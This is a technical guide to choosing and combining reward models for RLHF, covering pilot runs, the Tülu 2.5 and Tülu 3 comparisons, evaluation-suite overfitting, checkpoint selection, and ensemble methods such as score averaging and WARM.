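For the next trial, the policy generates several answers to each of about 10,000 training prompts, and the team uses each candidate to turn the same answers into preference pairs. The team then trains one DPO policy per candidate with identical settings and runs its usual tests on the trained policies. The Chatbot Arena experiment compared nine reward models this way, and the Tülu 3 team compared five LLM judges.

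Because DPO changes the policy's weights, a DPO trial can reveal side effects that best-of-N can't, such as a candidate whose labels improve chat but damage arithmetic. A useful control is a policy trained on pairs in which the longer answer is always marked as preferred. If a candidate's policy does no better than the control, the candidate's labels may reflect little more than a preference for length.

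A best-of-N trial can't show whether the candidate reward model spreads its scores widely enough for reinforcement learning, or whether the policy would produce new answers that the reward model overrates. Testing either requires a PPO run.

### Four reward models in Tülu 2.5

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO in the work that produced the Tülu 2.5 models. They evaluated four reward models with a leaderboard test, best-of-16 and full PPO runs. They built the reward models from Tülu 2 models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. They trained one of each size on UltraFeedback alone, about 61,000 pairs, and the other on a mix of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs.

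The policy was always Tülu 2 13B after SFT, which averaged 56.8 before PPO. The PPO average covers eleven tests in six categories, and each category counts equally. The best-of-16 average covers only eight tests, so the two averages aren't comparable.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | PPO average | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
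| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst policy, and the one with the lowest score produced the second best. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. With $d$ for the difference between a reward model's two ranks and $n$ for the number of reward models,

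$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The four rank differences between RewardBench and the PPO average are 2, 3, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 18, so Spearman's $\rho = 1 - 108/60 = -0.8$. The squared rank differences between best-of-16 and the PPO average add up to 6, so $\rho = +0.4$.

Four reward models are too few for either correlation to mean much. A random ordering of four models would give −0.8 or lower one time in six and +0.4 or higher three times in eight. The averages are also noisy. Elsewhere, the same paper gives an average of 61.7 for the set-up that scored 62.2 in the table. Using 61.7 instead would change the correlations to −0.4 for RewardBench and +0.8 for best-of-16.

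The order of the four policies may still reflect more than chance. Ivison and colleagues repeated the PPO runs with a different set of prompts that contained more mathematics and code. The averages were 62.4 for the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, 61.9 for the 13B one, 61.1 for the 70B mix and 60.9 for the 13B mix, the same order as before. Chance alone would reproduce that order one time in 24. For these four, training on UltraFeedback alone probably produced slightly better reward models for PPO, although at 13B the mix scored far higher on RewardBench.

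The choice among the four made little difference. Even the worst raised the policy's average by 4.8 points, and the best raised it by 6.0, compared with 4.2 for DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs. Malik and colleagues later found a similar plateau among decent reward models that matched the policy.

### What the average hides

The averages differ by at most 1.2 points, but the GSM8K scores differ by seven. GSM8K is one of two tests in one of the six categories, so those seven points add only 0.6 to the average. A team building a mathematics tutor would clearly prefer the 70B UltraFeedback reward model. A team that cares about chat might choose the 70B mix, which was third on average but led on AlpacaEval 2 by nearly five points.

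Single tests are also noisier than averages. Every GSM8K score in the study is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. If so, a seven-point difference is 14 questions, and each score has a 95% interval of about ±7 points. The 70B UltraFeedback reward model also had the highest GSM8K score with the other prompt set, at 56.5, which makes its lead in mathematics more believable than a single run would.

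High scores on AlpacaEval 2 also need caution, because a policy can earn them by learning to produce responses that GPT-4 rates highly. A GPT-4 model judges the test, and GPT-4 also labelled the preference data for these reward models. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study, writes in *RLHF roundup*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, that the PPO models were "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite their high AlpacaEval scores.

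Best-of-16 scores did not predict the results after PPO very well on GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2. On GSM8K, the 70B mix had the highest best-of-16 score of the four reward models, at 67.5, compared with 67.0 for the 70B UltraFeedback model, but after PPO it was 6.5 points behind that model. On AlpacaEval 2, the 70B mix had the lowest best-of-16 score and the highest score after PPO.

The training prompts probably explain part of the gap in mathematics. In the best-of-16 trials, the reward models scored answers to GSM8K questions directly, whereas the PPO runs used general prompts from UltraFeedback. When Ivison and colleagues trained on GSM8K's training questions instead, both 70B reward models produced large improvements, and the best policy rose from 46% to 62%. A reward model that is good in a domain may not improve the policy there unless the training prompts cover that domain.

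The effect of changing the prompts also depends on the policy. On Tülu 2 13B, switching to the prompts with more mathematics and code lowered the average by 0.4 points. On a policy built from Llama 3 8B, with the same 70B reward model, the switch lowered it from 65.8 to 58.9, and the reasoning score fell by 20 points. A team that had piloted on its older policy would have missed the larger drop. Pilots should therefore use the policy and prompts planned for the main run, along with the full reward, including additions such as the linear length penalty in *Rufus-Air* or Tülu 3's −10 for answers that don't finish within the token limit.

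### A budget for five candidates

Suppose a team wants to try five candidate reward models at four values of $\beta$ each. With Tülu 3's run times, each PPO run takes 28 hours on two nodes, or 56 node-hours. Twenty runs take 1,120 node-hours, or about 9,000 GPU-hours at eight GPUs per node. A team with two nodes would need about 23 days to finish them. Two more random seeds at each candidate's best $\beta$ would add ten runs and bring the total to 1,680 node-hours.

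The team can spend less by dropping candidates at each stage. In the plan below, a short PPO run is 60,000 episodes, a fifth of the full length, and takes a fifth of the time.

| Stage | Training runs | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 with five candidates | 0 | Little |
| DPO with five candidates | 5 | 20 |
| Short PPO with three candidates, one $\beta$ | 3 | 34 |
| Full PPO with two finalists, four values of $\beta$ | 8 | 448 |
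| Two more seeds for each finalist at its best $\beta$ | 4 | 224 |
| Total | 20 | 726 |

This costs less than half as much as running the full set of tests on all five candidates, and nearly all of the money goes on the two finalists. But a cheap trial can remove a good candidate. In the Tülu 2.5 study, the 13B UltraFeedback reward model came last in best-of-16 but second in PPO. It seems safer to use the cheap trials to remove candidates that clearly fail than to pick the top two when their lead is narrow.

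The team could also make each PPO run faster. Ivison and colleagues found that writing answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time. By having the policy write 512 answers at a time instead of 64, they cut a run from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell by 0.6 points. Using four answers per prompt and batches of 256 prompts took 32 hours and lowered the score by 0.3 points. These drops are about as large as the differences between reward models, so a team that uses faster settings has to use them for every candidate and can't compare the results with earlier runs at the slower settings.

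### Reading a pilot run

The same value of $\beta$ puts different amounts of pressure on different reward models, because they score on different scales and some are easier to exploit. In the Tülu 2.5 study, lowering $\beta$ caused a large drop in the average score with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, while the 70B one held up well and did better at a lower value. The researchers used 0.05 for the 13B reward models and 0.0325 for the 70B ones. If they had tested all four reward models only at a low $\beta$, the comparison would have been biased toward the larger ones.

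Comparing candidates at equal KL divergence from the starting policy is fairer than comparing them at equal steps. The team saves checkpoints throughout each run, measures the KL of each, and plots average scores on its own tests against KL. Suppose that after 300 steps, the policy trained with one reward model has moved 4 nats and gained 2 points, while the policy trained with another has moved 12 nats and gained 3. If the second policy had gained only 1 point when it passed 4 nats, the first reward model did better at equal KL, even though the second did better at equal steps.

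The height of the peak matters as well. A candidate that trails at 4 nats of KL may keep improving the policy until 20, while another's curve turns down at 6. If the main run will go that far, the slower candidate is the better choice. In Tülu 3's verifiable-reward runs, higher KL usually went with lower average scores, but in one set of runs Lambert and colleagues found the highest average at the largest KL. A run shouldn't be rejected for large KL alone.

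Answer length and the share of answers that hit the token limit often show signs of overoptimization before test results do. The team can also score the checkpoints with a second reward model not used in training, preferably one trained on different preference data, since reward models trained on the same labels may share the same errors. Reading a few dozen answers from each checkpoint takes about an hour and can reveal problems that no test covers, such as Tülu 2.5's chattiness.

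Repeated seeds show how large a difference has to be before it means anything. The gap of half a point between Tülu 2.5's two reports of the same set-up suggests a standard deviation of about 0.35 between runs. This is only a rough guess, since it comes from one pair. For $k$ runs per candidate, the standard error of the difference between two candidates is then

$$\text{SE} = 0.35\sqrt{2/k}$$

With three runs each, a gap of 0.6 points is about two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. A gap of 0.3 points would need eleven runs each to be equally strong evidence. Few teams can do that many, and a gap that small is a good reason to choose the cheaper or faster reward model.

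Each candidate should also get the same amount of tuning, unlike the algorithms in Tülu 3's early comparison. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) promotes its own reward model but treats rivals fairly. It averages PPO results over several seeds. Its reward model scores an answer with the help of a reference answer, so the paper tests each rival both with and without one and reports the better result.

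### Whether an early ranking lasts

Short pilots are useful only if the candidate that leads early still leads at the end. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 runs in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They took six 1.7-billion-parameter policies that had already gone through reinforcement learning and trained each for another 200 steps against each of nine versions of its reward model. The control version kept the original preferences, and the other eight gave more or less credit for headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of external resources. Two stronger reward models supplied the gold scores.

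Before any of these runs began, the researchers forecast the outcome from answers that the policies had already written. If $q$ is an answer's quality, and $\Delta r$ is the amount by which the edit changes its reward, the expected change in the policy's average quality is

$$\Delta \bar q \approx \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}(q,\, \Delta r)\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance over the policy's answers to one prompt, and early in training $\kappa$ is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. Training makes the answers that gained reward more common. If those answers tend to be good, the covariance is positive and quality rises. If $q$ is replaced by the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, the same formula predicts that gap.

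Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranking of the edits had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ranking by that gap and 0.89 with the ranking by gold score. By step 200 the ranking of these edits had reversed under both RLOO and GRPO, so a team that had picked the best edit after 30 steps would have picked one of the worst.

The researchers also tested three real upgrades to the reward model, and their ranking stayed the same up to step 200. This is more encouraging for a team comparing published reward models, which also differ in many ways at once, but three items would keep their order by chance one time in six. In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Wang and colleagues link the reversal to some policies having moved further from their starting point, which is another reason to compare candidates at equal KL.

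Each of their steps used 512 answers, so the forecasts held for about 15,000 answers and the ranking had reversed by about 100,000. The short PPO run in the budget above falls between these points, at 60,000 episodes. Learning rates and policy sizes differ too much for an exact comparison, but a run of that length may be too long for the early ranking to hold and too short for the final ranking to appear.

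Ordinary reward models can also lose an early lead, as in the Pythia runs that tested reward variance. In the Tülu 2.5 study, Ivison and colleagues trained their best policy for three passes through the prompts instead of one. IFEval scores peaked halfway through the first pass and GSM8K scores at the end of it, while AlpacaEval 2 scores were still rising after the third. A pilot that stopped after half a pass would measure IFEval at its peak but GSM8K before its peak, so the result would depend on which test the team used.

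Short runs are a particularly poor way to choose $\beta$. Wang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how far a feature of the answers moves after a change in the reward:

$$\Delta s(t) \approx \frac{1-e^{-\eta\beta t}}{\beta}\; C$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ the time since the change, and $C$ the covariance of the feature with the change in reward. When $t$ is small, the fraction is close to $\eta t$ and $\beta$ drops out. Their runs agreed that the initial response did not depend on $\beta$. At the start of an ordinary PPO run the reason is easy to see, since the policy is still identical to the reference and the KL penalty has nothing to charge for. This is why the budget above uses a single $\beta$ for the short runs and leaves the other values to the finalists.

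The covariance forecast needs no training, so a team can calculate it from the answers it sampled for best-of-N. The team scores each answer with a trusted judge, puts the candidate reward models' scores on a common scale, and compares how strongly each model's scores vary with the judge's among answers to the same prompt. The covariance combines two properties from the previous section, since it is high only if the reward model orders the answers well and spreads its scores widely. It predicts only the first training steps, but it may be good enough to replace the shortest pilots.

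A short PPO run is still useful for finding failures. In two of the eight edits, answer length grew uncontrollably, and by the end 48% and 30% of the answers hit the length limit. At this stage, the team can reject any candidate that makes the policy collapse or hardly changes it. To choose between the remaining candidates, the team needs runs that reach the KL it expects in the main run.

### The downstream evaluation suite

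All these comparisons depend on the tests the team runs on the policy. If the team uses the same tests to choose data, reward models, settings and checkpoints, it gradually selects for whatever happens to raise scores on those tests. Lambert and colleagues guarded against this in Tülu 3 by using twelve development tests for every decision and not looking at scores on seven other tests until the models were finished.

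The unseen tests cover the same skills, except safety. The team designed them separately and tried to make the prompts resemble ordinary use. The prompts give clear instructions and don't present worked examples as earlier turns of a conversation. One of the tests, IFEval-OOD, is a new test modelled on IFEval, with 52 constraints that IFEval doesn't contain.

The table shows how the 8B model's scores changed from SFT to the final version on one development test and one unseen test for each skill.

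| Skill | Development test | SFT | Final | Unseen test | SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 65.9 | 68.2 | GPQA | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard | 67.9 | 66.0 | AGIEval | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 31.5 | 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 35.4 |
| Coding | HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | BigCodeBench | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Instructions | IFEval | 72.8 | 82.4 | IFEval-OOD | 17.6 | 24.3 |
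| Average | | 64.9 | 68.8 | | 29.9 | 32.4 |

On average the improvement carried over to the unseen tests, which supports the team's conclusion that the recipe generalises. Mathematics scores rose by 12 points on MATH, which the team had used throughout, but by only 3 on DeepMind Mathematics, which it had not. Lambert and colleagues attribute much of the gap to formatting. The policy had learned to write in LaTeX, as MATH often requires, and kept doing so on DeepMind Mathematics, where it disrupted the reasoning and the program that extracts the answers. They also write that later training stages improved coding on the harder unseen test, but only the 70B model improved. The 8B model dropped four points, which is only about six of the 148 problems.

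Instruction following shows the clearest case of overfitting to the development suite. The team had generated training data for the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval, the development test, covers, along with synthetic mathematics and coding problems. An SFT model trained without these data scored 53.6 on IFEval, compared with 72.8 for the full version. On IFEval-OOD, which tests new constraints, it scored 18.0 and the full version scored 17.6. A reward model that produced the same 19-point gain on IFEval in a pilot would have looked like the obvious winner, even if it brought no gain on new constraints.

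Training against a reward model can also raise scores on one good test while lowering them on another. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, training against a 72B reward model raised the ArenaHard scores of three policies by 18 to 20 points and lowered their IFEval scores by 12 to 21. For the 8B reasoning model, an average of the two scores would hardly change. The developers attribute the IFEval losses partly to a conflict between human preferences and strict obedience to constraints. They then ran a further stage with verifiable rewards, which raised that model's IFEval score from 45.5 to 83.3 and lowered its ArenaHard score by less than four points. A loss in a pilot therefore matters less if a later stage can repair it than if training against the reward model is the final stage.

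The suite should include at least one test for every skill the team wants to keep, even skills unrelated to the reward model. Before the pilots begin, the team can write down each test's weight and how large a loss on any test would rule a candidate out, so that it isn't tempted to decide which tests matter after seeing which candidate won. The team should keep the unseen tests unseen until it has chosen a candidate, because using them to pick between finalists makes them development tests too.

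### Choosing a checkpoint

The best checkpoint often comes before the end of a run. For its final runs, the Tülu 3 team tested the policy every 100 steps at 8B and every 40 steps at 70B, and chose checkpoints by their development scores. For the 8B model, it looked mainly at MATH and IFEval, which test two of the skills that the stage was training.

Picking the best of many checkpoints makes a run look better than it is. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each score had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.35, the highest score would be about half a point too high on average. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it is still similar in size to the gaps between good reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes most of the small changes in knowledge and chat scores after its mathematics stage to evaluation noise and checkpoint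 selection.

The team can limit this by testing every candidate's run at the same number of points and smoothing the curve over neighbouring checkpoints before picking a checkpoint. It can then retest the chosen checkpoint with freshly sampled answers and compare candidates only on the new scores. More samples per question also help. *Nemotron-Cascade* averaged 64 attempts at each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, and eight at each problem on several other tests. Fresh answers remove only the luck of sampling, so only the unseen tests can show whether a checkpoint did well because it suits those particular questions.

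## Combining several reward models

Pilot runs don't always show which reward model is best. The gap between two candidates may be small enough that noise could explain it, or one may improve mathematics while another improves chat. A team can then train against several reward models at once (an ensemble), usually by merging their scores into one.

An ensemble can also reduce the number of pilot runs. A team that trains against the average of five candidates doesn't have to find out which is best. It still has to pilot the ensemble, because a combination can fail in ways that don't show up when its members are tested separately.

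### Mean, minimum and disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to merge the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that $k$ reward models give to the same answer:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

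With the mean, one reward model that badly overrates an answer can still pull the combined score up. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer, but it also gives a good answer a low score if just one member underrates it. The third rule subtracts the variance of the scores, scaled by the coefficient $\lambda$, so an answer loses reward when the members' scores differ.

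Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Reward model 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Reward model 3 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Mean | **1.1** | 0.8 |
| Minimum | −0.5 | **0.7** |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.46 | **0.80** |

The mean selects A and the minimum selects B. The disagreement penalty selects B when $\lambda$ is above about 0.23 and A when it is lower. The right choice depends on whether reward model 3 detected a flaw that the others missed or scored a response incorrectly.

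Using the minimum or the penalty also requires scores with a common zero. Ordinary training doesn't provide one because it fixes only the gaps between scores. If reward model 3 scored all answers to this prompt three points higher, it would still rate B above A by the same margin, but the minimum would now be higher for A, by 1.8 to 0.8. The mean would still be higher for A, because both answers gain the same amount.

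In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero. A team using downloaded reward models can instead have each one score the same group of answers to a prompt, then subtract that model's average from its scores before combining them with the others. The team should also put the scores on a common scale, since a reward model whose scores have ten times the spread of the others would dominate even the mean.

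### Ensembles against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a gold reward model in place of human judges, as in the original overoptimization experiments. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy 1.4 billion. In the main runs, each ensemble contained five proxy reward models of 44 million parameters each. All five trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which changed the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the examples. To imitate disagreement among human annotators, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped.

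In best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, three ways of combining five reward models were tested: the mean, the minimum and a disagreement penalty. Compared with the average result of using each model alone, all three raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70% as the maximum). These percentages depend on where the reward scale has its zero, so the shapes of the curves are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when the mean was used to choose answers, but not when the minimum or the disagreement penalty was used.

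Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced it but didn't stop it. With either rule, adding a small KL coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final score was considerably lower.

The members' disagreement during these runs helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the disagreement penalty. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards answers that some members scored far higher than others did. Ensembles of four or five members worked noticeably better than ensembles of three in most cases, and going from four to five made little difference.

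These gains are measured against the average member of the ensemble, so they may overstate the benefit to a team that has already run pilots. That team would otherwise use the best member, which is harder to beat. The researchers also flipped labels at random, which made the errors unusually favourable to ensembles. Human labellers share some biases, such as preferring longer answers, and every member can learn them.

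### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results, using human preference labels for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare five reward models that shared a pretrained model with five that did not.

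On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on pairs of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they picked the same one only 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% if they didn't. This disagreement couldn't have shown up in benchmark scores, because the models differed mainly on answers outside the test data.

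The next table gives the share of prompts on which the selected answer beat an answer from the SFT policy, according to a larger reward model. The summarization task used Reddit posts, and the dialogue task was to continue a conversation helpfully.

| Selection by 3B reward models | Summaries, best of 64 (%) | Dialogue, best of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five with the same pretraining, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
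| Five with different pretraining, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Five with different pretraining, minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Here the mean did better than the minimum, whereas more cautious rules did best in the noisy experiment by Coste and colleagues. The difference may come from the quality of the reward models being combined. In the summary task, cautious rules slightly beat the mean only with smaller reward models, for which Eisenstein and colleagues suggest random variation is a bigger problem. A team with large, well-trained reward models has good reason to start with the mean, which also doesn't require the models' scores to share a zero point.

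A standard formula shows why different pretraining helps. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the mean of $k$ members has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five reward models with a correlation of 0.4 cuts the variance to 52% of a single model's. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 84%, and adding more models can't bring it below 80%. Adding near-copies of one reward model therefore soon stops helping.

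Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent overoptimization under PPO. In the dialogue task, the researchers used their smallest reward models and halved the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025. For policies trained on a single reward model, the score from the larger reward model then fell from 1.03 to −0.35. For policies trained on the mean of five reward models with different pretraining, it fell much less, from 1.75 to 1.22.

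Ensembling also failed to reduce some of the policies' flaws. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After PPO, about half of the policy's answers were lists, whether it was trained with the ensemble or with any one of three of its members. In the summary task, training against an ensemble doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text copied from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

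Neither the minimum nor the disagreement penalty can stop a habit that every member rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, which is useful, but may agree confidently on answers far from their training data. PPO can push the policy towards those answers. A team couldn't have foreseen the problem with the lists from the labels, since preferred and rejected answers contained them equally often. It would have had to read the policy's outputs or track simple statistics such as length and formatting.

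PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, detected more overoptimization than the larger reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble. A team that trains with an ensemble therefore needs an evaluator that is not part of it, even if this means leaving a good reward model out of the ensemble.

### Averaging weights

Running several reward models takes more memory and computing than running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this by averaging the reward models' weights instead of their scores. If $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ are the weights of $M$ reward models, the combined model has weights

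$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Averaging the weights of several reward models produces one reward model of the original size. Averaging two unrelated neural networks normally produces nonsense, because the weight at the same position can have a different function in each. Averaging works here because all the reward models start from the same pretrained language model and their weights stay close to it. When Ramé and colleagues mixed two such reward models in different proportions, the mixture's accuracy was at least as high as the weighted average of their accuracies.

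Averaging reward models helps only if the models differ. The researchers varied the order of the training data, the learning rate and the dropout rate, and started some models from different checkpoints of the same SFT run. Averaging two checkpoints from a single reward-model run takes less training time, but it gave lower accuracy.

In a simplified mathematical model, weight averaging should also be less affected by random errors than score averaging. If a training run learns to use some feature of the text with probability $p$, averaging the scores of many runs makes that feature's influence on the final score proportional to $p$, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to $p^2$. A feature that 90% of runs learn would count three times as much as one that 30% learn under score averaging, and nine times as much under weight averaging. This fits the results of an experiment with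 25% of the labels swapped, in which the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score ensemble did and was more accurate on summaries from new policies.

By the same calculation, weight averaging can't remove a bias that every run learns. If they all learn to reward length, $p$ and $p^2$ are both 1, so the bias keeps its full weight. Ramé and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

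They tested the method on summarization, using the large language model PaLM-L to label the preference pairs and later to judge the trained policies. A policy trained on the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained on the best single one, which is a harder baseline than the average member used in the other two studies. Averaging ten reward models delayed overoptimization further but didn't improve the policy's peak performance, possibly because the four additional models were less accurate.

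Picking the best single reward model was difficult even in this small experiment. Of the two most accurate models, the one that was less accurate on new summaries did better in one of the best-of-N tests. By averaging the reward models, the researchers avoided relying on the accuracy ranking.

The comparison with score ensembles is less complete because the researchers tested only two members, to save compute. At that size, weight averaging produced clearly better policies in reinforcement learning than the score ensemble did. The researchers did not compare six averaged reward models with a six-member score ensemble, or with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining. The second comparison would be especially useful because weight averaging requires shared pretraining, which made ensembles less effective in the T5 experiments.

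Weight averaging suits a team that trains its own reward models. It is usually impossible with a shortlist of downloaded models, because the candidates come from different model families. A team that trains its own can average the models from the learning-rate trials it runs anyway, so the method may require almost no extra training. However, the averaged model can't show where the original models disagree. A team that wants to use disagreement as a warning signal has to keep at least a few of the originals and score samples of the policy's answers with each one.

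### A reward model for each domain

If the candidates are good at different things, averaging them weakens each one where it is strongest. A team can instead send each prompt to the reward model that handles its domain best. Correctness tests by Frick and colleagues show how much this could help. Of the nine reward models tested, InternLM2-7B had the best accuracy on instruction following, at 64%, and the second best on mathematics, but on coding it was 30 points behind OffsetBias, which scored highest there.

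Across the five tests, InternLM2-7B averages 60% and OffsetBias 64%. Using OffsetBias for coding and InternLM2-7B for everything else would give about 66%, not far below the 69% of Athene-RM-70B, a model more than four times their combined size. This estimate is slightly too high because it uses the same scores to choose the models and to measure the result, though luck can't explain most of the 30-point gap in coding. It also measures only accuracy, not the quality of a trained policy.

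PPO trains one policy on all the domains at once. If the coding reward model's scores are spread three times as widely as the chat reward model's, coding prompts will change the policy more strongly, even if the team didn't intend this. Rescaling each reward model's scores within its own domain reduces this problem. The team also needs a rule for prompts that belong to two domains, such as a request for code that could be dangerous. Using the minimum of the two scores is attractive for these prompts, because an answer should score well only if it is both useful and safe.

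Developers can also build the division into one model. A mixture-of-experts reward model contains several specialised parts, called experts, and a small network that chooses which to use for each prompt. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes one such model, notes that earlier designs that choose experts by the prompt's meaning are generally slower to run.

### Choosing among reward models during training

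A team can also switch between reward models as training proceeds. Bandit algorithms, named after slot machines, are a natural method for this. They try several options with unknown payoffs and gradually favour those that pay best. Here each option is a reward model, and the payoff is the policy's improvement after training on a batch of answers that the reward model has scored. A common rule picks the reward model $m$ with the highest value of

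$$\hat\mu_m + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_m}}$$

where $\hat\mu_m$ is its average payoff so far, $n_m$ the number of batches it has scored, $t$ the total number of batches, and $c$ a constant that sets how much the algorithm explores. Suppose that after 100 batches one reward model has an average payoff of 0.30 from 60 batches and another has 0.25 from 10. With $c$ at 0.2, their values are about 0.36 and 0.39, so the algorithm tries the second one again because it has seen less of it.

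The payoff is hard to measure. If it comes from the reward models' own scores, the algorithm may favour whichever model is easiest to exploit. A trustworthy payoff needs verified answers or an independent judge, but a team with a good judge for every batch could train on that judge's scores directly. The payoff from one batch is also a poor guide to long-term effects. The early ranking of the edited reward models later reversed, so a bandit that learned from early gains would have favoured the wrong ones.

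Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues, and Ramé and colleagues all kept the same combination throughout a run, so their results don't support changing it partway through. A fixed average is also easier to test in a pilot and makes it easier to find the cause when training goes wrong.

### Ensembles of LLM judges

Combining LLM judges modestly increases agreement with human votes. On the human-preference part of PPE, Frick and colleagues compared an ensemble of judges with single judges given the same instructions.

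| Votes | Judge ensemble (%) | Best single judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.59 | 67.71 (GPT-4o) |
| Instruction following | 69.77 | 68.38 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Mathematics | 73.58 | 72.57 (GPT-4o) |
| Coding | 67.98 | 68.06 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Voter preferred the shorter answer | 55.27 | 59.90 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

The overall gain of 0.88 points is probably real, given about 16,000 votes. But it is much smaller than the three-point gap that did not predict which of two reward models would train the better policy. Frick and colleagues did not train a policy on the ensemble's outputs, so its value for training is unknown.

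The ensemble's main advantage may be that it ranked at or near the top in most categories, while the best single judge varied by category. But when voters preferred the shorter answer, the ensemble scored almost five points below Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 52% on those votes, and combining judges doesn't remove a preference for length that most of them share.

For comparison, Athene-RM-70B agreed with 66.6% of all the votes, and it scores an answer in a single pass. A judge ensemble gains two more points, but it needs several large models to read every pair and write a verdict. That may be practical for labelling 10,000 DPO pairs once. In reinforcement learning, it would multiply the computing needed for judging, which already takes far more than scoring with a scalar reward model.

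### Memory, speed and reported use

The main drawback of a score ensemble is the memory it needs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so five take 80 gigabytes, which is all the memory on many data-centre GPUs. Five 70-billion-parameter models would take 700 gigabytes, or at least nine such GPUs, not counting the memory the policy needs.

The effect on speed is smaller, because most of PPO's time goes to generating answers. In the Tülu 2.5 runs, generation took 95% of the time. Even if scoring had taken all of the remaining 5%, running five reward models one after another would have lengthened training by only about 20%. Training the reward models also takes little compute. Tülu 3's reward model took nine hours on eight GPUs, so five would take 45 node-hours, less than one of Tülu 3's full PPO runs.

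Ensemble members can share most of their weights to reduce memory use. According to *UMM-RM*, one approach puts several scoring layers on top of a single language model, and another gives each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The paper cites a comparison in which the adapters were better at preventing overoptimization. In both designs, the members still share the same pretraining, so combining them is unlikely to remove errors that come from the base model.

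Laboratories have published research using several reward models for years. Ramé and colleagues trace score averaging to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues that helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, then used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the second may have missed errors it shared with the first. The Eisenstein study and *WARM* both come from Google researchers, but neither shows that Google used these methods in a released model.

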